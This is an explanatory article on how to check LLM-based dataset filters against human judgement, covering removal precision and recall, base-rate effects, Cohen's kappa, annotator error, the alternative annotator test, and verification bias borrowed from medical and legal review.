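# Can automatically cleaned datasets be trusted? Checking language-model data filters against human judgement

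## How a language model cleans a dataset, and the four ways a decision can turn out

Data filtering means removing unwanted items from a dataset before using it to train or test a machine-learning model. Engineers long did this with hand-written rules, such as dropping every web page where hardly any lines end in punctuation. Today they often use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, because it can apply a criterion written in ordinary English. The LLM makes mistakes across millions of items that no person will read. To estimate how many, people have to judge a sample of the same items and compare their decisions with the LLM's.

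### What people clean, and why

Most of the text that developers filter comes from the web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages. The archive holds around 250 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). A lot of this text is spam, menus and advertising, so filters discard a large share of it. One well-known recipe, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.1% of the text it starts with after filtering and removing duplicates (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026). Developers also filter for safety. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen,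 Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025).

Fine-tuning comes later and uses far smaller sets of worked examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In an early case, described in *AlpaGasus* (2023), ChatGPT graded the 52,002 examples in a set called Alpaca, and 9,229 were kept. In *Multi-News+* (2024), Choi, Yun and colleagues cleaned a collection of news articles paired with summaries, used to train models to summarise. The crawler that gathered the articles had also picked up cookie notices and subscription prompts, and an LLM marked 27,052 of the 153,091 documents as irrelevant.

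Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models, also need cleaning, because a question with a wrong answer key penalises a model that answers it correctly. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this can distort rankings. Models now write many benchmark questions, and other models filter out the bad ones. Ott, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this process for *VL-DocIR*, a benchmark for finding pages in long documents, generating 388,389 queries and keeping 271,760.

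### From a written criterion to a removal

Albalak and colleagues divide every method of this kind into two parts. A utility function gives each item a number, and a selection mechanism turns the number into a decision, often by comparing it with a threshold. Filtering is the case where the only decisions are to keep or remove an item.

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents, illustrates the steps. Its makers' criterion was that a page should be useful for teaching at primary or grade school. They chose this level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. They then turned the criterion into a prompt, the written instruction that the model receives with the text of each page. The prompt sets out a scale on which points add up. A page earns one point for some basic information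 on an educational topic, even if it is surrounded by advertising, and a fifth if it is outstanding teaching material. The model writes a short justification and then a total from 0 to 5.

To choose a threshold, the makers trained small models on data filtered at several cut-offs. They settled on a score of 3 and removed everything below it, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the prompt and adds only information about the language of the page.

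The criterion needs as much scrutiny as the model. A clear and accurate page about commercial leases would teach a ten-year-old little, so a filter that removes it from FineWeb-Edu makes no error by the stated criterion, even if a lawyer might find the page useful. In this field, a "bad" item is therefore one that a human judge applying the stated criterion would remove, and a "good" item is one that the judge would keep.

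### Verdicts, scores and students

The simplest filters ask the LLM whether to keep or remove each item. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a summary with its source articles and asked which articles were relevant to the summary. They ran the model five times on each set and took the majority answer, for about $550 in total. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, split the criterion for a benchmark question into five checks, such as whether the question avoids revealing its own answer, and dropped any question that failed one. If each of five checks wrongly failed 2% of good questions, and the errors were independent, the checks together would remove almost 10% of the good questions.

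Other filters have the model give each item a score, then apply a cut-off. *DKL* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and keeps only those rated 10. This reduced one set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. Scoring lets the builder change the cut-off later without running the model again.

Running a large language model over trillions of tokens costs too much, so people who clean web text often train a smaller model (the student) to imitate the large one's scores (the teacher's). For FineWeb-Edu, the teacher scored only 460,000 pages. The student, a small classifier, learned from 410,000 of those scores and then scored the entire collection. The teacher had therefore scored almost none of the pages that were removed. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) applies the same idea to single lines of text. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a student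 of 0.6 billion parameters that can also edit or rewrite a page instead of deleting it.

Some designs fall between these. *AutoClean* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has LLM agents write cleaning rules from a few samples and then runs the rules over the rest. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which targets knowledge relevant to biological threats, starts with a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to be checked further. A small classifier checks the rest to avoid removing harmless biology. Harmful documents with too few listed terms never reach the classifier, so it can't remove them.

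### The two-by-two table

Whatever its method, a filter removes or keeps each item, and a human judge would also have removed or kept it, so there are four possible outcomes. Builders sometimes skip the human judgement. They train one model on the filtered data and another on data with random removals, and take a better result from the first as a good sign. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) makes this comparison but acknowledges that beating random removal does not establish precision and recall against the true errors. Measuring those requires someone to label items by hand.

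Ott and colleagues labelled 1,438 of their generated queries and then asked an LLM for a direct verdict on each.

| Human verdict | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 237 | 203 | 440 |
| Good | 62 | 936 | 998 |
| Total | 299 | 1,139 | 1,438 |

The removal rate, *r*, is the share of all items that the filter removes, here 299 of 1,438, or 21%. The base rate is the share of items that were bad before cleaning, 440 of 1,438, or 31%. The four rates that measure the filter's errors differ mainly in their denominators.

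| Rate | Definition | Ott and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|
| Removal precision, *P* | bad items removed ÷ all items removed | 237 ÷ 299 = 79% |
| Removal recall | bad items removed ÷ all bad items | 237 ÷ 440 = 54% |
| Wrongful-removal rate | good items removed ÷ all good items | 62 ÷ 998 = 6% |
| Residual error rate, *m* | bad items kept ÷ all items kept | 203 ÷ 1,139 = 18% |

Several of these measures have other names. Medical statisticians call recall "sensitivity" and the wrongful-removal rate the "false positive rate", which equals one minus specificity. Ott and colleagues call the residual error rate the "false omission rate", and lawyers who check automatic document searches call it "elusion".

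About four in five of the queries this filter removed were bad. It still missed nearly half of the bad queries, so their share of the dataset fell only from 31% to 18%. The same model caught more bad queries when it scored each query on four criteria and the filter removed a query if any of the scores was below 0.75. Recall rose to 67% and the residual error rate fell to 14%, but removal precision dropped to 70% and the filter removed twice as large a share of the good queries.

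### Which class counts as "positive"

Precision and recall always refer to a "positive" class, but papers differ on whether the positive items are those the filter removes or those it keeps. Cho and Lee treat failure as positive, so their precision of 50.8% for question filtering means that about half of the questions the filter rejected in the sample were bad. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports precision of 0.88 or higher, meaning that human annotators also accepted at least 88% of the items the filter accepted. Because the two figures measure different things, they can't be used to judge which filter is better.

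When "positive" means kept, precision equals one minus the residual error rate, and recall equals one minus the wrongful-removal rate. Choi and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.984 on 153 documents. The filter kept 127 relevant documents, removed 24 irrelevant ones and removed 2 relevant ones by mistake, so the residual error rate was zero and the wrongful-removal rate was 2 in 129. Removal precision, which the two published scores do not give, was 24 in 26, and removal recall was 24 in 24. The scores for the "Clean" class in *FinerWeb-10BT* need the same conversion.

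The choice of denominator can also make an error rate misleading. Cho and Lee report a false-negative rate of 4.2%, because the filter wrongly kept 20 bad items out of 480 audited items across two filtering stages. But only 240 of the audited items had passed the filter, so the error rate among the kept items in the sample was 8.3%.

### A million documents

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are bad, and a filter has a removal recall of 90% and a wrongful-removal rate of 5%.

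| Human verdict | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Good | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Removal precision is 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or 15%, so more than five in six removals were mistakes. Yet only 1,000 of the 941,500 remaining documents are bad, a residual error rate of about 0.1%, compared with 1% at the start. The cleaned set is therefore clean by most standards, even though most of the removals were wrong. A builder who publishes only one of these figures leaves the reader to guess the other. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports that 81% of the benchmark questions a statistical method flagged as suspect were mislabelled or subjective, as were 3% of the unflagged ones. If every flagged question were deleted, these would be the removal precision and the residual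 error rate.

The low precision in the example comes from the base rate. Good documents outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so 5% of the good pile is much bigger than 90% of the bad pile. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for removal recall and *w* for the wrongful-removal rate. Then:

*P* = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

*m* = *b*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*))

With recall fixed at 90% and wrongful removals at 5%, the same filter gives these results on different collections:

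| Base rate | Removal precision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

As the proportion of bad items in the raw data rises, bad items make up more of both the removed set and the kept set. Removal precision measured on a test set full of bad items will therefore overstate the filter's precision on a cleaner collection.

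Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the human ones, hides the problem. The filter in the example is right on 95% of documents, but a filter that removed nothing would be right on 99%. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) included such a baseline when they tested how well LLMs spot badly written multiple-choice questions. On student exams, where humans had labelled about 7 to 8% of cases as flawed, always answering "not flawed" was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.

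GPT-5's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was also much lower on the exams (0.37) than on research benchmarks (0.63), where about 26% of the labels recorded a flaw. The exams' lower base rate of flaws could account for nearly the whole drop, so the lower score need not mean that GPT-5 copes worse with exam questions. Its accuracy and F1 on the research benchmarks imply a recall of roughly 62% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 12%. At the exams' base rate, those same two rates would give an F1 of about 0.39.

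Which of the two questions matters more depends on what the data are for. Cho and Lee would rather lose valid benchmark questions than keep flawed ones, since a flawed question spoils the benchmark. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep a chosen subject out of a model, goes further. Its filter removes 99% of medical documents at a precision of 0.45, and a fifth of all the text is lost with them. The low precision was deliberate, because the threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in. *FinerWeb-10BT* takes the opposite approach, keeping some poor lines to avoid losing good ones. A builder with that preference needs to check the removed text as well as the text that was kept. Yu and colleagues had an LLM review pages that older hand-written rules had removed, and it judged between 31% and 65% of them worth keeping, depending on the rule. Until a person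 has checked those judgements, though, the figures measure only disagreement between two automatic filters.

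## Making the human reference labels and measuring agreement with them

A reference label is a person's judgement of an item, and the builder counts a filter's mistakes by comparing its decisions with these labels. But annotators misread pages, get tired and disagree about borderline cases, so the labels contain errors too. When bad items are rare, even a small annotator error rate can make a good filter look poor.

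### From written guidelines to three scores per page

JQL is a project to filter web pages in 35 European languages by educational value. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected human scores to help choose the LLMs that would judge the pages. They sampled pages that FineWeb-Edu's teacher model had already scored from 0 to 5. They took 100 pages at each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 available with a score of 5, for a total of 511.

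Choosing pages by score gave the annotators a fair number of good ones, which a random sample of the web would not have done, but it also made the set unrepresentative of the web. About 59% of its pages fall below FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3, whereas that cut-off removed 91% of the text in the full collection. Error rates from the 511 pages would need reweighting before they could be applied to the web as a whole.

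The annotators' guidelines were the same prompt that FineWeb-Edu's makers had written for the LLM. This is sensible, because if people and model work from different instructions, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is a mistake. In a pilot without training, some annotators partly misunderstood the task despite having the guidelines, so Ali and colleagues held a training session in which they went through the prompt with everyone. In the main round, three people independently scored each page, with the page, guidelines and scale shown on screen.

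The 15 annotators were colleagues from the lab, and some were authors of the paper. Most had degrees in computer science; the others came from English studies, physics and mathematics. Colleagues are easier to train than strangers hired online and probably more careful, but they may also share blind spots. None listed a degree in education, although the criterion concerns material for teaching schoolchildren.

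The researchers then translated the 511 English pages into 35 languages, using the translation service DeepL for 22 and GPT-4o for the other 13. They discarded GPT-4o's output when a language classifier did not recognise it as the target language. This produced about 17,500 documents, but the human scores all come from the 511 English originals. The translations test whether an LLM gives a translated page the score that people gave the original. An LLM could do that and still misjudge pages originally written in Irish or Maltese, which may differ in subject and style.

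### Combining labels and settling disputes

With several labels per item, the builder can outvote a careless annotator and see which items are hard. Ali and colleagues took the majority score, or the average where there was no clear majority. They found a majority on 78.5% of the pages, and the highest and lowest scores were no more than two points apart on 86%. They regard this as high agreement.

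The first figure is less impressive than it looks. If three people picked scores at random from a six-point scale, at least two would match 44% of the time (1 − 5/6 × 4/6). Annotators whose scores differ by at most two points can also disagree about whether to keep a text, since scores of 2, 3 and 4 fall on both sides of a cut-off of 3. When the only options are keep and remove, three annotators always produce a majority, so a builder using such labels should report how often all three agreed.

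On a few pages, the scores were more than three points apart. The researchers read these pages and concluded that the pages' educational value was a matter of opinion. Averaging hides such disagreement, because scores of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three scores of 3.

The usual alternative is adjudication, in which another person, ideally with more expertise, reads the disputed item and decides. This works well when an annotator has missed something, but less well when the criterion doesn't settle the case. The builder can then rewrite the guidelines, or report the filter's error rates with and without the disputed items. Such disputes are common. Annotators for DataComp-LM, the project behind DCLM-Baseline, agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and people judging texts in African American Language agreed little on whether the texts were appropriate or stereotyping.

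Adjudicators should recheck items on which human annotators disagree with each other. If they recheck only the items where the filter's decision differs from the human label, the filter's score can rise but never fall. Suppose an annotator carelessly approves a page of spam. If the filter removed the page, the adjudicator corrects the label and the filter's score rises. If the filter kept it, nobody rechecks the page, and the shared mistake counts as a correct decision.

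### Hiding the model's verdict

Asking annotators to correct a model's labels seems quicker than asking them to label from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who marked themes in quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people labelled each quote. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either listed under the quote or already highlighted on the form.

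The suggestions saved no time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per New York quote without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions and adopted many of them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the reference, the LLM's measured performance rose significantly.

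An earlier experiment, *The LLM Effect* (2024), found a similar shift among expert annotators assigning topics to transcripts. Their labels matched the LLM's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some of that increase may be real improvement, if the suggestions included topics the annotators had overlooked. But a builder who wants to measure the model can't tell improvement from deference, so the labels no longer provide independent evidence. Both experiments used tasks with several defensible answers. The effect may be smaller for a plainer question, such as whether a document is a cookie notice, but hiding the model's verdict from annotators still makes sense because it takes no extra work.

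### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare the human labels with the filter's decisions is percent agreement, also called overall accuracy. If a human and a model each remove 50 of 1,000 items, and 20 of those are the same items, they agree on 940 items, or 94%.

| | Model removes | Model keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human removes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Human keeps | 30 | 920 | 950 |
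| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The filter and the human annotators agree on 940 of 1,000 items, or 94%, but almost all of that agreement comes from the 920 items that both kept. Each removed 50 items, and only 20 of these were the same, so removal precision and removal recall are both 40%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If each removed 5% of items at random, both would remove an item 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would keep it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5% of items. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*꜀ for chance agreement:

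κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*꜀) ÷ (1 − *p*꜀) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the human and the model were about 37% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower scores considerably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than percent agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human labels 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51.

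Kappa depends on the base rate, and this weakness matters a great deal for filtering. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they had passed nearly all of the dogs. The researchers then changed the shared verdicts to an almost even split between yes and no, leaving the seven disagreements as they were. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

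A filter's kappa also depends on the base rate. The previous section's example filter had a removal recall of 90% and a wrongful-removal rate of 5%. Measured against correct labels, its kappa would be 0.25 where 1% of items are bad, 0.74 where 10% are bad and 0.85 where half are. A builder who measures kappa on a balanced test set therefore can't expect the same value on the web, and two published kappas are hard to compare unless the base rates are similar. Verbal grades for kappa, such as "fair" or "almost perfect", don't solve this problem, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs behind them somewhat arbitrary.

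Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls it a paradox that kappa can be low when agreement is high, and attributes this to very common outcomes or to a rater who favours one answer. One proposed remedy, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the observed agreement, minus one. For the 1,000 items above it equals 0.88, which again hides the model's failure on bad items.

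A more useful supplement is to calculate agreement separately for each verdict. For removals, agreement is twice the number of items both raters removed, divided by the sum of their removal counts, which gives 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. For kept items, it is 97%. The figure for removals is also the filter's F1 score, because the formulas are the same.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects more broadly that kappa measures how consistent two raters are, whereas someone choosing an LLM judge wants to know how accurate the judge is. This seems right for a filter. Once the builder treats the human label as correct, precision and recall describe the filter's errors more directly. Kappa is more useful for comparing two annotators when neither one's labels are taken as correct.

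### Scores, ranks and thresholds

Many filters assign scores, so researchers have to choose how to measure agreement between those scores and human ones. Ali and colleagues chose Spearman correlation. They ranked the pages by human score and by the model's score, then correlated the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship.

They objected to F1, here an average of the F1 scores for the six possible grades, for two reasons. It treats every wrong grade as equally wrong, so a model that gives a 4 where people gave a 5 loses as much as one that gives a 0. It also gives a lower score to a model that uses the scale differently from people, even if the model ranks the pages correctly.

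Ali and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was among the best models they tested at ranking pages but among the worst by F1. Its F1 was low because its scores tended to be one point higher than the human ones. If they had selected models by F1, they would have rejected one of their best rankers over a fault they could fix by moving the cut-off.

Spearman correlation doesn't show where a filter's cut-off should be. Suppose people score 500 pages, 100 at each score from 0 to 4, and a model scores every page exactly one point higher. The Spearman correlation is 1. But with a cut-off of 3, the model keeps all 100 pages that people scored 2, so a third of the pages it keeps should have been removed. Raising the model's cut-off to 4 would remove every error.

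Other errors are harder to repair. Suppose the model scores most pages as people do, but gives a 3 to every page they scored 2 and a 2 to every page they scored 3. The rank correlation is still 0.9, because it averages over the whole scale and these mistakes move pages by only one step. But with a cut-off of 3, every one of these mistakes changes whether the filter keeps the page. The filter removes half of the good pages, and half of the pages it keeps are bad.

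Models use the scale differently, so Ali and colleagues kept only pages above the 60th or 70th percentile of each model's scores. This prevents a model that gives high scores from keeping more pages than one that gives low scores. The percentile sets the share of pages removed, but not the share of removals that are mistakes. If only 10% of a crawl is good, the top 30% must be at least two-thirds bad. If 60% is good, keeping the top 30% throws away at least half of the good pages. To tell which case applies, builders need human keep-or-remove labels for pages around the cut-off.

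### What annotators' mistakes do to the score

So far we have treated the human label as correct. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 items are bad, the filter is perfect, and a single annotator mislabels 5% of the good items and 5% of the bad ones.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator marks as bad | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Annotator marks as good | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
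| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The filter removed exactly the 100 bad items, and the annotator marked 95 of them as bad, so measured precision is 95%. But the annotator also marked 495 good items as bad. Each of these counts as a miss even though the filter was right to keep it, so measured recall is 95 ÷ 590, or 16%. A builder who trusted these labels would conclude that a perfect filter had missed about five out of six bad items.

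The base rate is again responsible: if half of the items were bad, the same annotator would give the filter 95% on both measures.

More labels help if the annotators' mistakes are independent. Taking the majority label of three annotators lowers the error rate from 5% to about 0.7% and raises the perfect filter's measured recall to 58%. With five annotators, measured recall reaches about 90%. Alternatively, a second person can read only the items that the first marked as bad, and an item counts as bad if both agree. This takes 590 extra readings instead of 10,000 and raises measured recall to 78%, although measured precision falls to 90%. The choice of items to reread depends only on the first annotator's labels, so this method doesn't favour the filter the way rechecking its disagreements does.

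However, independence is a strong assumption. If the guidelines are misleading, as they evidently were for some of JQL's untrained annotators, several people may make the same mistake, and voting won't remove it. Mistakes that annotators share with the filter inflate its score. For example, if both mistake advertisements for tutorials, every such page in the sample counts as a correct decision by the filter.

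### Comparing the model with another person

Disagreement between annotators limits the score that any filter can reach, so many researchers also measure how well the annotators agree with each other. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SciLitLLM*, did this for two filters used to build a language model for scientific literature. One was a small classifier that discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of a collection of textbooks and papers. The other was an LLM that graded artificial training examples. Four people scored 50 unfiltered items of each kind, using the same prompts as the models. The researchers then calculated the average Spearman correlation between pairs of people, and between each person and the filter.

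| Data | Person with person | Person with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and papers | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Training examples | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the filters align closely with human judgement. A filter can agree with people better than they agree with each other because human labels are noisy. When two people disagree, either may be wrong, whereas a filter that never erred would disagree with a person only when that person was wrong. In the example of the perfect filter, kappa would be 0.26 between the filter and the annotator, but only 0.14 between two such annotators.

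A filter could therefore do better than match the human figure. If each person's score is the true quality plus independent errors, a perfect judge's correlation with a person would be roughly the square root of the correlation between people. For the textbooks and papers, the square root of 0.58 is 0.76, which is what the filter achieved. For the training examples, the square root is 0.94, so the filter fell short at 0.88, even though it nearly equalled the human figure. However, the correlations could also be this high because the people and the filter all relied on a superficial cue, such as garbled text. The estimates are also rough, because there were only 50 items of each kind, and rank correlations don't show how many of the discarded texts were rightly discarded.

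### The alternative annotator test

It is hard to know how large a gap between the two figures is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a yes-or-no test of whether an LLM's labels are good enough to use in place of a human annotator's. They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

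The researcher sets aside one annotator, say Anna, and checks for each item whether Anna's label or the LLM's matches more of the remaining annotators' labels. A tie counts for both. The researcher then calculates the percentage of items on which the LLM did at least as well as Anna, and the percentage on which Anna did at least as well as the LLM. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's percentage is higher than Anna's minus an allowance. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators in these tests.

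The allowance reflects the lower cost of using an LLM. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. These figures are generous. With an allowance of 0.2, an expert could be closer to the other experts on 25% of items and the LLM on only 10%, and the LLM would still win, given enough items. On nine of the ten datasets in their experiments, at least one of the six models passed, but results varied between tasks and between aspects of the same task. On images of skin lesions, for instance, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

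The basic version of the test has a serious flaw when applied to filters, because it can pass one that removes nothing. Calderon and colleagues point out that where 89% of the human scores are 5, a model that always answers 5 would pass because of all the ties. The same problem arises when a filter removes nothing and each annotator removes 5% of items. An annotator can do better than this filter only on the items that annotator removed, so the annotator's advantage can't exceed 5 percentage points. That is below even the smallest recommended allowance, so with enough items the filter passes. Tests of filters should instead use the version Calderon and colleagues offer that weights rare labels more heavily, so that each class contributes equally.

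An LLM also passes the test more easily when the human annotators are less reliable. Calderon and colleagues found this in simulations that varied how often people and the LLM gave random labels. A builder could therefore get a favourable result by hiring careless annotators, so the researchers want agreement between annotators reported alongside the result. They also describe a variant for when only one expert is available, which suits specialised criteria such as dangerous biology. It takes the expert's labels as the standard and compares how closely the LLM and non-experts match them.

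Three of the authors later helped develop a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human labels each and measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle several annotators. They then replace one human label per item with the LLM's and measure agreement again. The LLM passes if they can be confident that the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%.

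Correcting for chance makes it harder for a poor filter to pass this test. If people removed 5% of items and had an alpha of 0.6, adding the filter that removes nothing would lower alpha to about 0.29, a much larger drop than the 0.04 the test would allow. On a set of images with known answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

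Across 20 datasets, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt. Many of the models were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, so a builder can't assume that a strong model will pass on a new task.

An LLM that passes preserves what the annotators have in common, including their mistakes, so the test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with people, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations even random answers began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. An LLM can also pass when compared with all the annotators but fail when compared with one group of them. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had judged for safety, four models passed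 overall, but three of them failed when the researchers compared them only with Latinx annotators.

Neither test estimates how many good items a filter removes or how many bad ones it leaves behind. Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items are often enough for a verdict, but if 1% of a collection is bad, 100 random documents would contain one bad document on average. The LLM could pass almost entirely on its handling of good documents, and the builder would still know almost nothing about its removal recall.

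## Sampling removed and kept items: what each sample can show

Once annotators can label items reliably, a builder who worries about losing good data can have them label a random sample of removed items to estimate removal precision. The builder can't estimate removal recall from this sample, because the bad items the filter missed are all among the items it kept.

### Why precision doesn't reveal recall

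Lawyers face the same problem on a large scale. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and its lawyers often look for them with keyword searches. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes an experiment that Blair and Maron published in 1985. Lawyers and paralegals searched the records of a case about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, but they had found only 20% of the relevant documents, which they couldn't tell from the retrieved documents alone.

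Suppose a filter removes 10% of a dataset, and people agree with 90% of the removals. The bad items it removed make up 9% of the dataset. If the filter kept no bad items, its recall (the share of all bad items that it removed) is 100%. If 10% of the kept items are bad, those also make up 9% of the dataset, and recall is 50%. People can't distinguish these two cases by checking more removed items.

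A sample of kept items does distinguish them. Let the dataset contain *N* items. The filter removes *rN* of them, and a share *P* of these is bad, which makes *rPN* bad items removed. It keeps (1 − *r*)*N* items, and a share *m* of these is bad, which makes (1 − *r*)*mN* bad items missed. Every bad item belongs to one group or the other, so *N* cancels and:

removal recall = *rP* ÷ (*rP* + (1 − *r*)*m*)

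The same reasoning applied to good items gives:

wrongful-removal rate = *r*(1 − *P*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *P*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*))

The builder knows *r* from counting, and estimates *P* from the removed sample and *m* from the kept sample. The denominator of the recall formula is also an estimate of the base rate.

Recall depends much more on *m* than the wrongful-removal rate does. In the example, raising *m* from 0 to 10% halves recall but raises the wrongful-removal rate only from 1.1% to 1.2%. A builder who cares only about lost good data can therefore learn most of what they need from the removed items, as long as most of the kept items are good.

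Recall is most sensitive to *m* when the filter removes very little. If a filter removes 1% of a dataset with 90% precision, and 1% of the kept items are bad, its recall is 48%. For recall to reach 90%, no more than 0.1% of the kept items could be bad.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Patients who screen positive usually have a biopsy or another definitive examination, while most patients who screen negative do not. If researchers calculate accuracy only from the patients who had the definitive examination, they overestimate sensitivity (recall) and underestimate specificity.

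*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and only 40 of the 400 others. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers that the scan detected (50 ÷ 75 × 100) and 50 that it missed (5 ÷ 40 × 400). The corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

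Begg and Greenes proposed this correction, which is the recall formula with *r* = 20%, *P* = 67% and *m* = 12.5%. Researchers have often overlooked the need for it. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein later found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

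The correction works only if the biopsied patients with normal scans resemble the other patients with normal scans. If doctors chose the ones with worrying symptoms, the 12.5% would be too high for the rest. Dataset builders can avoid this problem by sampling kept items at random. A sample of documents that users had complained about would be biased, however large it was.

Annotators also need to judge removed and kept documents by the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that researchers will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity if they use a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the direction of the bias can vary. A similar problem would arise if builders gave removed documents to experts and kept documents to crowdworkers, because any difference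 between the two groups could come from the annotators.

Even with a sound design, estimated recall can depend on very few items. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Its researchers had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

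### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers now test for missed documents by reading a random sample of the null set, the documents their search did not retrieve. The null set corresponds to the items a filter keeps, and the elusion rate, the share of relevant documents in the sample, corresponds to *m*.

A low elusion rate doesn't by itself show that a review worked well. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant. Its elusion rate is only 1%, but its recall is zero.

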